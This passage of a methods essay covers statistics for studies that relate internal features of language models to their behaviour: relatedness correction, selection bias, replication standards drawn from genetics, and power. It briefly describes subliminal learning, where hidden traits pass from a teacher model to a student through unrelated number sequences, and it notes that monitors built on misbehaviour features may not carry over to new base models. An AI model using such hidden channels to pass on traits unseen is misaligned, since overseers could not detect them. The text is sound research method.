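Some traits pass through training data only if the models also have closely related weights. Cloud and co-workers (2025) called this *subliminal learning*. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on those numbers. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12%, although the numbers had no visible connection to owls. The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models.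 They also proved that if the two start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

Distillation between unrelated model families can pass on traits visible in the text, such as a style of refusing, while hidden traits spread mainly between closely related models. Shared starting weights matter in distillation because the student is trained directly on the teacher's outputs. When Chang and colleagues gave two separate pretraining runs the same random initial weights, they detected no effect on which prompts the models refused.

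### Correcting a feature-behaviour test for relatedness

No published study appears to have used a matrix from PhyloLM or TokenPrint to correct a test of a feature against a behaviour. The mixed model described earlier would need little change:

behaviour = a + b × feature + c₁ × capability + c₂ × log size + c₃ × release date + g + error

The measured similarities serve as the relatedness matrix for g. A researcher could proceed as follows:

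1. Choose prompts for measuring relatedness that have nothing to do with the behaviour, and compute the similarity of every pair of models.
2. Estimate how much of the behaviour's variance follows this matrix, then estimate b.
3. Generate artificial behaviours that follow the matrix but ignore the feature, and check that the test reports about 5% of them as significant at the 0.05 level.
4. Repeat the analysis with a matrix from the weights or from documented lineage, and report how much b changes.

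The PhyloLM similarity can be used as a covariance because it is the cosine between two lists of probabilities, so the matrix never implies a negative variance. The corrected TokenPrint scores lack this guarantee. The background similarity between unrelated models is harmless because adding the same amount to every entry of the matrix only changes the intercept.

The first step matters because these matrices come from outputs, whereas geneticists compute relatedness from genes, not the trait. If the prompts included harmful requests, models with the feature would look related because they refuse alike, and the correction would remove the effect under study. Even neutral prompts carry some information about performance. Yax and colleagues trained a predictor on all model families but one, and its predictions of the remaining family's benchmark scores correlated with the true scores at 0.68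 on average.

A single matrix may also give the wrong weight to different kinds of relatedness. TokenPrint assigns high similarity to models trained on the same data. But in the study by Chang and colleagues, sharing a pretraining run raised the similarity of refusal profiles more than five times as much as sharing a data recipe did. A statistical model with separate inherited terms for weights and data would estimate their relative importance from the behavioural data, although 20 or 30 models would be too few to estimate both terms precisely.

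Models can also drift in a consistent direction over generations of fine-tuning. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that descendant models on Hugging Face moved from multilingual towards English-only use. A relatedness matrix accounts for similarity between relatives but not for a trend shared by all lineages, so the number of generations since the base model should be a separate covariate.

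### Released models are a selected sample

Developers release the models they consider good enough, and this choice can create a correlation that does not exist among all the models they trained. Suppose a feature improves benchmark scores and has nothing to do with refusing harmful requests. A developer adds the two together, on a common scale, and releases only models with a high total. A released model with little of the feature must then refuse well, and one that refuses poorly must have a lot of the feature. If both quantities have normal distributions, the effect is large:

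| Share of models released | Correlation among released models if the true one is 0 | True correlation that would appear as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.47 | 0.47 |
| 25% | −0.61 | 0.61 |
| 10% | −0.71 | 0.71 |

The last column shows that selection can also hide a real association. Even selecting on behaviour alone weakens it. If developers released only the better-behaved half of their models, a true correlation of 0.70 would fall to about 0.51, because the released models would vary less in behaviour.

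Real release decisions involve more considerations, and nobody outside the companies knows how many models they discard. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite one documented case, in which Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a comparison site and released the best. Choosing the highest score also picks out lucky ones. If k equally good variants have scores with correlation ρ, the best score is too high on average by

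excess = standard error × √(1 − ρ) × m

where m is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal values, about 2.0 for 27 variants. For one family of Qwen fine-tunes, Yang and Chen estimated ρ at 0.46, which would give an excess of about 1.5 standard errors. Developers who test more variants will have more inflated scores, so a feature common in their models can appear to improve performance.

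This kind of adjustment cannot recover the discarded models. Suites such as DataDecide avoid the problem because they include every planned run, regardless of how it turned out.

### Pairs of models are not independent

Some studies compare models in pairs, for instance to see whether models with similar internal features also make similar mistakes. Twenty models form 190 pairs, but each model appears in 19 of them, and one unusual model affects all 19. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, write the value for models i and j as

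pair value = μ + g(i) + g(j) + e(i, j)

where g is the effect of a single model and e belongs to that pair alone. With n models, the variance of the average over all pairs is

4 × var(g) / n + var(e) / number of pairs

If var(g) and var(e) are both 1 and n is 20, the variance of the average is 0.205. If we treated the pairs as independent, we would get 3/190, or 0.016, which is 13 times too small. The 190 pairs estimate the average about as precisely as 15 independent pairs would.

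Tieman and Markou studied 703 pairs from 38 models. They measured how differently two models write by how poorly their answers compress together. They then tested whether pairs that write more differently choose the same wrong answer less often. They resampled models instead of pairs to estimate the uncertainty on each benchmark. The association, adjusted for capability and for differences in meaning, was negative on all ten benchmarks and averaged −0.216. The interval for this average, from −0.309 to −0.122, reflects variation between benchmarks. It does not show how much the result would change with other models, because all ten benchmarks used the same 38 models.

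A permutation test of pairs should likewise shuffle models. To test whether models that are similar internally also behave similarly, a researcher reorders the models in one of the two similarity tables, moving each model's row and column together, and recalculates the correlation between the tables. This keeps each model's pair scores together. Wu and colleagues similarly shuffled lineage labels among their 32 models and left the 496 pair scores unchanged.

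Shuffling models still assumes that they are interchangeable, but related models are not. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) tests whether tools built on one model's activations work in another, using all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models and more than 16,000 runs. The models come from five families, which form only ten pairs, so a claim about transfer between families in general has to rest on those ten. The ten pairs also overlap, because each family appears in four of them.

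## Replication standards for cross-run findings

With only a handful of independent model families, a single study can rarely rule out every other explanation for an association. The finding therefore has to hold in models that were not used to discover it. Geneticists adopted this standard after many of their early results failed to meet it.

### Candidate genes for depression

Before GWAS, the serotonin transporter gene was a favourite candidate gene for depression because researchers thought serotonin was central to the condition. The review *Major Depressive Disorder* counts more than 1,500 studies of variants in over 200 candidate genes, and their results conflict.

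Most studies of how candidate genes interact with a person's circumstances used samples that were far too small. Among 103 such studies from 2000 to 2009, the median sample was 345 people. In that literature, 96% of new findings were significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts. When a variant failed to replicate, some researchers proposed that it mattered only for people under stress, and others that a different variant in the same gene was responsible. Both ideas led to more small studies with positive results. A researcher whose SAE latent fails in new training runs can similarly get positive results by switching to a similar latent, another layer or a subset of the prompts.

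In 2019 geneticists followed a preregistered plan to test the 18 genes most studied for links to depression, in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence that any of the well-known variants affected depression, alone or in combination with adversity. One variant passed a lenient threshold for one measure of depression, with an effect of under 2% per copy. As a group, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes. The samples were large enough to give a more than 99.99% chance of detecting effects as large as those in the earlier literature, so the earlier findings were almost certainly false, even though they had a plausible biological explanation.

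The number of successful replications means little unless we know how many to expect. The same geneticists also retested the 16 strongest signals from a depression GWAS in an independent sample. Only three passed, but the median power of these tests was just 14%, and the geneticists had expected between two and seven to pass.

### The 2007 criteria and the consortia

The US National Cancer Institute and the National Human Genome Research Institute convened a working group to decide what counts as a replication. Its report, *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (2007), proposed criteria that include the following:

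1. The sample is large enough to distinguish the proposed effect from no effect.
2. The data are preferably independent. Researchers should avoid splitting one adequate study into two weak ones.
3. The trait is the same or very similar, and so is the population.
4. The effect has a similar size and the same direction, for the same variant or one almost perfectly linked to it.
5. The result is significant under the genetic model that the first study used.
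6. Where possible, an analysis of both datasets together gives a smaller p-value than the first study alone.

The fourth criterion is meant for cases such as DTNBP1, a gene that researchers first linked to schizophrenia in Irish families. Later European studies reported confirming the link, but they found different risk variants, so it was unclear whether they had replicated the original finding. It may be just as unclear whether two studies that each find a "deception latent" in a different model have found the same thing.

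The sixth criterion is useful when a replication is positive but not significant. Suppose a planned test finds a correlation of 0.70 in 20 runs (p = 0.0006), and a second study of 20 new runs finds 0.40 (p = 0.08). The two correlations do not differ significantly, though many readers would call this a failed replication. Pooling them gives a correlation of about 0.57 (p ≈ 0.0002), which is stronger evidence than the first study alone. If the first study had instead selected the feature as the best of a million, the pooled p-value would still need a correction for a million tests.

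Geneticists formed consortia that pool many studies to reach adequate sample sizes. Sample size affects replication even for well-established associations. *Robust replication of associations across patient-mediated and provider-sourced EHR data* retested thousands of them in two sets of American health records, and 53.8% replicated in the larger set but only 5.8% in the smaller one.

Pooling studies does not remove a bias they share, as errors in the GIANT consortium's height data showed. Ioannidis, Boffetta and colleagues therefore grade the amount of evidence, the extent of replication and the protection from bias separately in *Assessment of cumulative evidence on genetic associations*. A finding replicated on ten fine-tunes of one base model would score well on replication but poorly on protection from bias.

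### Brain-wide association studies

Neuroscientists have had similar trouble relating brain scans to ability and mental health. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, examined three datasets with about 50,000 people in total, whereas the typical imaging study has about 25. In their main dataset, the median correlation between a brain measure and a psychological one was 0.01 in magnitude. Only the strongest 1% exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. With 25 people, the 99% confidence interval for a correlation was ±0.52, so two studies could easily reach opposite conclusions.

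Marek and colleagues counted a replication as successful if the association passed the same threshold in two samples of equal size. At the 0.05 level, this happened about 5% of the time with fewer than 500 people per sample, and 25% of the time with 1,964. Correcting for multiple tests made success rarer, because true associations then had to pass a stricter threshold twice. Detecting the strongest 1% of associations with 80% power required about 2,200 people without a correction and 9,500 with one.

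Others replied that better designs need fewer people. In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) combined many brain connections into one predictive model and tested it on people whose data they had not used to fit it. Samples of 75 to 500 people were enough for replicable results on five of six traits, although all the data came from one high-quality project with young adults. A score that combines many latents might likewise need fewer training runs than a separate test of each latent, but it has to be tested on whole lineages that were left out when fitting it.

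Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) showed in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* that the choice of participants affects how many a study needs. To detect the relationship between age and grey matter volume reliably, they needed about 200 people when most were near the middle of the dataset's age range, but fewer than 100 when they favoured the youngest and oldest. Age has a much stronger relationship with the brain than most psychological traits do, but a wider spread in a variable generally makes its effect easier to detect.

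Researchers do not yet know whether typical associations between features and behaviour are as weak as those in brain imaging. They can easily measure a model repeatedly, which should help, but this does not strengthen the underlying association.

### From new prompts to new model families

A replication of a cross-run finding can change very little or almost everything. The table runs from the weakest kind to the strongest.

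| What is new | What stays the same | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The models | The association does not depend on the original prompts |
| Fine-tuning seeds | Base models and fine-tuning data | It does not depend on particular fine-tuning runs |
| Pretraining runs | Data recipe and architecture | It holds for models trained in this way |
| Data recipes | Architecture and most training settings | It does not depend on one dataset |
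| Model families | Little by design, though some data may overlap | It may hold for language models more widely |

A failed replication is more serious when the new test is closer to the original. An association that disappears with new prompts may never have been real, whereas one that fails to replicate in a second model family may still hold in the first. The 2007 working group likewise concluded that failure to replicate a finding in a human population of different ancestry does not necessarily invalidate it.

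How much evidence each step adds depends on the behaviour. Repeating a finding with a new fine-tuning seed adds very little if fine-tunes of one base model are nearly identical, as they were in the refusal study by Chang and colleagues.

The type of claim determines how many new models a replication needs. Researchers can repeat an intervention one run at a time, because each run gives its own estimate of the effect. A correlation across runs cannot be estimated from a single run, so replicating it on new pretraining runs requires a set of them.

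The researcher should fix the feature's definition, the direction of the effect and the analysis before looking at the new models. Fixing the direction halves the chance that an unrelated feature passes. The analysis includes the prompts, the judge, the covariates and the rule for excluding runs.

The feature's definition is harder to hold constant, because SAE latents differ between runs. One option is to keep the feature itself, for example by applying a shared dictionary to every model or defining an attention head by what it attends to. The other is to keep only the procedure, such as "train an SAE on layer 24 and take the five latents that best separate the groups". This second option can support only the weaker claim that the procedure finds predictive latents in each run, not that those latents represent the same thing.

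### How many runs a study needs

For a true correlation r, the number of independent runs is approximately

n = ((z₁ + z₂) / artanh r)² + 3

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, z₁ depends on the significance threshold and z₂ on the desired power. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power z₂ is 0.84. With r = 0.3, artanh r is 0.31 and n is about 85. Testing a million features with a Bonferroni correction raises z₁ to 5.45 and n to about 416.

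| True correlation | One planned test | Ten tests | A million tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 | 1,325 | 3,937 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 142 | 416 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 47 | 134 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 21 | 56 |

With nine seeds, an observed correlation has to be at least 0.67 to be significant in a single test. For an 80% chance of reaching that level, the true correlation has to be about 0.8. In a scan of a million features, the observed correlation would have to exceed 0.99 to be significant.

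Because of the winner's curse, researchers should plan a replication for a smaller effect than the original study reported. Bush and Moore therefore recommend that replication samples in genetics be larger than the original ones.

Power calculations are still unusual in studies of many models, but *STAMP* (2026), which predicts how well image classifiers cope with unfamiliar data, includes one. It reports that a rank correlation test on 27 models has a power of at least 0.68 if the true correlation is 0.5, and at least 0.96 if it is 0.7. The paper also reports a power above 0.998 for its own results, but it calculates this by treating the observed correlations as the true ones. Any study that observed very strong correlations would appear well powered by this method, even if they arose by chance. The simulation also assumes that the models are independent, so the test would have less power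 on related models than the simulation suggests.

Extra fine-tunes of the same base model help little. Suppose each base model has four fine-tunes, and both the feature and the behaviour have an intraclass correlation of 0.9. The variance factor is then 1 + 3 × 0.81 = 3.43, so a study that needed 85 independent runs needs about 292 fine-tunes. That takes 73 base models, only 12 fewer than with one fine-tune each.

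Increasing the feature's spread across runs helps much more. If the correlation is 0.3 and the researcher can double the feature's standard deviation without changing anything else, the correlation rises to about 0.53 and the number of runs needed falls from 85 to about 25. One way to do this is to strengthen or suppress the feature during training. Choosing data recipes that happen to produce extreme values is riskier, because a recipe can also change the behaviour through something other than the feature. The study should report the slope as well as the correlation, because the larger correlation is partly a result of the wider spread.

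### Searching on some lineages and testing on others

In a two-stage design, the researcher searches all features in one set of lineages and tests a short list in another. In genetics, this saved money because measuring a few variants cost much less than measuring hundreds of thousands. With language models, training the runs often accounts for most of the cost, so the saving is less obvious. The table compares three designs for a million features and a true correlation of 0.5, each with an 80% chance of overall success.

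| Design | Search runs | Test runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scan with a strict threshold | 134 | 0 | 134 |
| Loose search, then a test of about 100 features | 91 | 71 | 162 |
| Two full scans, both with the strict threshold | 152 | 152 | 304 |

The search in the second row uses a threshold of 0.0001, which about 100 unrelated features pass by chance. The test then corrects for 100 features instead of a million and counts only effects in the predicted direction. This design needs about half as many runs as scanning everything twice. It needs 28 more runs than a single scan, but a single scan provides no independent confirmation.

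The two-stage design needs the least new compute when the search runs already exist. In the study by Chang and colleagues, training each one-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning it and generating its answers took roughly 777 GPU-hours. At that rate, 71 test runs would take about 55,000 GPU-hours, and 134 runs for one large scan would take about 104,000. Searching a larger collection of public models reduces the compute further. With 110 search runs and a threshold of 0.00001, only about ten unrelated features remain, and the test needs 52 new runs. Researchers can also search in small models and test in larger ones, if they can define the feature the same way in both.

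Splitting an existing collection lowers the chance of success, as the 2007 working group warned. Dividing 134 runs into two halves of 67, with the same thresholds as in the second row, reduces it from 80% to about 60%. Skol and co-workers showed in 2006 that two-stage genetic studies detect more if the final analysis combines both stages. The combined analysis has to correct for the full million features, and it does not show separately that the finding holds in new lineages, so researchers should report both the combined result and the separate replication result.

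### Replications and preregistration in interpretability

A few recent studies have applied these standards. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) retrained a three-billion-parameter detector several times, changing only the fine-tuning seed in the training command. For each seed, it trained a new SAE and chose five features by the original procedure. The success rule, fixed in advance, required one test to come out as predicted and two other predictions to hold on two metrics each.

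Only one of the three seeds met the rule, though several individual predictions held in all three. A real effect that passed each of three independent parts of such a rule 80% of the time would pass all three only 51% of the time, so one success in three seeds is weak evidence against the original finding. But it shows that even a new fine-tuning seed can change whether the rule is met.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to reproduce in open models Anthropic's report that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme word for the next line of verse at the end of the current one. Interventions at different positions in the text produced a curve of the same shape, but none of the probes found the features for planned words that Anthropic had described, so the study replicated the effect without its mechanism. The original report also gave no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, so the replication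 had to rely on guesses for both. Two methods of choosing features led to different conclusions from the same interventions.

Counting seeds can overstate how much a replication covers. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) used five fine-tuning seeds per condition on three base models. The seeds changed the starting weights of the added LoRA matrices and the order of the data, but all five students in a condition learned from the same teacher-generated text. The confidence intervals therefore do not measure how much the result would vary with newly generated text. The paper treats each animal or other target of the teacher's preference as one replication, but for a claim about language models in general, the sample is three base models.

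Some papers have also begun to preregister their predictions. Chang and colleagues registered each prediction with its main metric and a rule for interpreting the result, then listed both their later changes to the rules and the analyses they chose after seeing the data. *From Plato to Aristotle* lists every registered prediction with its outcome, and when a clear trend misses its threshold, it reports both the failure and the size of the trend. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which studies automated descriptions of neurons and SAE features, wrote out three possible outcomes in advance for one test. It also discloses that one comparison in its main text was the third registered metric of a test.

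*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, because a researcher can quietly weaken a verbal claim such as "this head is an induction head" when the evidence falls short. The paper reports that three of its most useful results came from clearly missing such thresholds. But preregistration does not correct a bad design. A study could register a comparison of 80 fine-tunes from two base models, follow its plan exactly and still report an association that is due entirely to which base model each fine-tune came from.

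### What a cross-run study should report

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper found both partly correct, but the two could not be compared directly because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, which could lead to common guidelines. They want the guidelines to set minimum requirements, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

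*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) has a more detailed checklist for studies that treat language models as psychological subjects, and much of it also suits cross-run research. The middle column below lists standards from published proposals, and the last column adds those needed to handle the problems of lineage and large feature sets.

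| Item | Published proposals | Addition for cross-run studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Lin: number of clusters and intraclass correlations | Number of lineages, and any known links between them |
| Tests | Lin: a plan for multiple tests and a stopping rule, both fixed in advance | Every feature, layer, prompt set and judge tried, including abandoned ones |
| Correction | Working group: correction across all tests | The smallest p-value that the design allows |
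| Power | Working group: power for a range of effects | Power calculated from lineages instead of models |
| Consistency | Working group: agreement between subgroups | The estimate for each lineage |
| Confirmation | Working group: independent data where possible | Lineages set aside before the search and used once |
| Null results | Working group and Lan and colleagues: publish them | The smallest effect that the result rules out |
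| Materials | Lin: prompts, raw outputs and code | Checkpoints, SAEs and the run-by-feature table |

These items add to the reporting steps in the Dead Salmons paper, which apply as much to explaining a single model as to comparing models.

Estimates for each lineage let readers see whether one base model produces the whole association, and they make later pooling possible. For a correlation between features that are constant within lineages, a plot with one point per lineage serves the same purpose.

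A null result is informative only if the study could have detected an effect. With nine runs and an observed correlation of zero, the 95% interval extends from −0.66 to 0.66. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends equivalence tests for such cases. The researcher names the smallest effect that would matter and tests whether the true effect is smaller. If the true correlation is zero, a study needs about 92 independent runs to have 80% power to rule out correlations of 0.3 or more in either direction. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes slightly fewer runs.

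That paper also avoids overcounting independent runs. The MultiBERTs collection includes results for 125 fine-tunes, made with five fine-tuning seeds for each of 25 pretrained models. The paper uses one fine-tuning seed throughout, which leaves 25 independent runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) similarly counts training runs rather than checkpoints, which it treats as repeated measurements of the same run. It also identifies the designs that have only one run.

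The run-by-feature table is small enough to release, at about 400 megabytes for 100 runs and a million features with four bytes per value. Other researchers could use it to repeat the scan with a different correction for lineage. A developer that will not release its weights could still release the table, although readers would then have to trust its measurements.

### When only one lineage is affordable

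The main objection to these standards is that they require too much compute. Pretraining 85 one-billion-parameter base models would take about 63,000 GPU-hours at the rate in the study by Chang and colleagues. For the largest models, even a second pretraining run only to check an interpretability result is hard to justify. If the field accepted only findings from dozens of lineages, it would have no accepted findings about the models that people use most.

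Many useful claims do not need replication in other lineages. A developer can intervene on a feature to establish whether it controls misbehaviour in the developer's own model, and can test on new fine-tunes whether the feature predicts misbehaviour among descendants of that base model. One well-studied lineage is also enough to show that a mechanism can occur, but not how common it is or whether a monitor built on it will work on the next base model.

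The genetics working group also accepted that replication is sometimes impossible, for example with rare diseases, and recommended supporting the interpretation with laboratory evidence in such cases. Interventions can provide similar support for a finding from a single large model.

Researchers can also estimate the variation between runs in small models and then check one large one. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* uses three to five seeds per size for its smaller models in controlled settings, and one to three for the larger ones. Suppose that removing a feature lowers misbehaviour by an average of 20 percentage points in ten small runs, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Another such run should then show a reduction of 8 to 32 points, with 95% probability. A reduction of 2 points in the large model would fall outside this range. The comparison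 assumes that the effect and its variation do not change with model size, which one large run cannot test.

Developers could also form a consortium in which five of them test the same feature definition by intervention, each in its own model. They would need to share only their estimated effects and standard errors. If the feature had no consistent effect and the models were independent, all five estimates would have the predicted sign one time in 32 (p = 0.03). Distillation and shared training data weaken that independence, so participants would have to disclose both.

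When none of this is possible, the claim has to be limited to what the available runs support. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) measured how supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes a model's activations and compared the change with the variation between repeated runs. It also examined a public model's later stage of preference training, but repeating that stage with two or three seeds would have taken more compute than all its other results combined. The paper therefore reported the later stage only descriptively, without using a noise estimate from a different training procedure, and left it out of the claim in its title.
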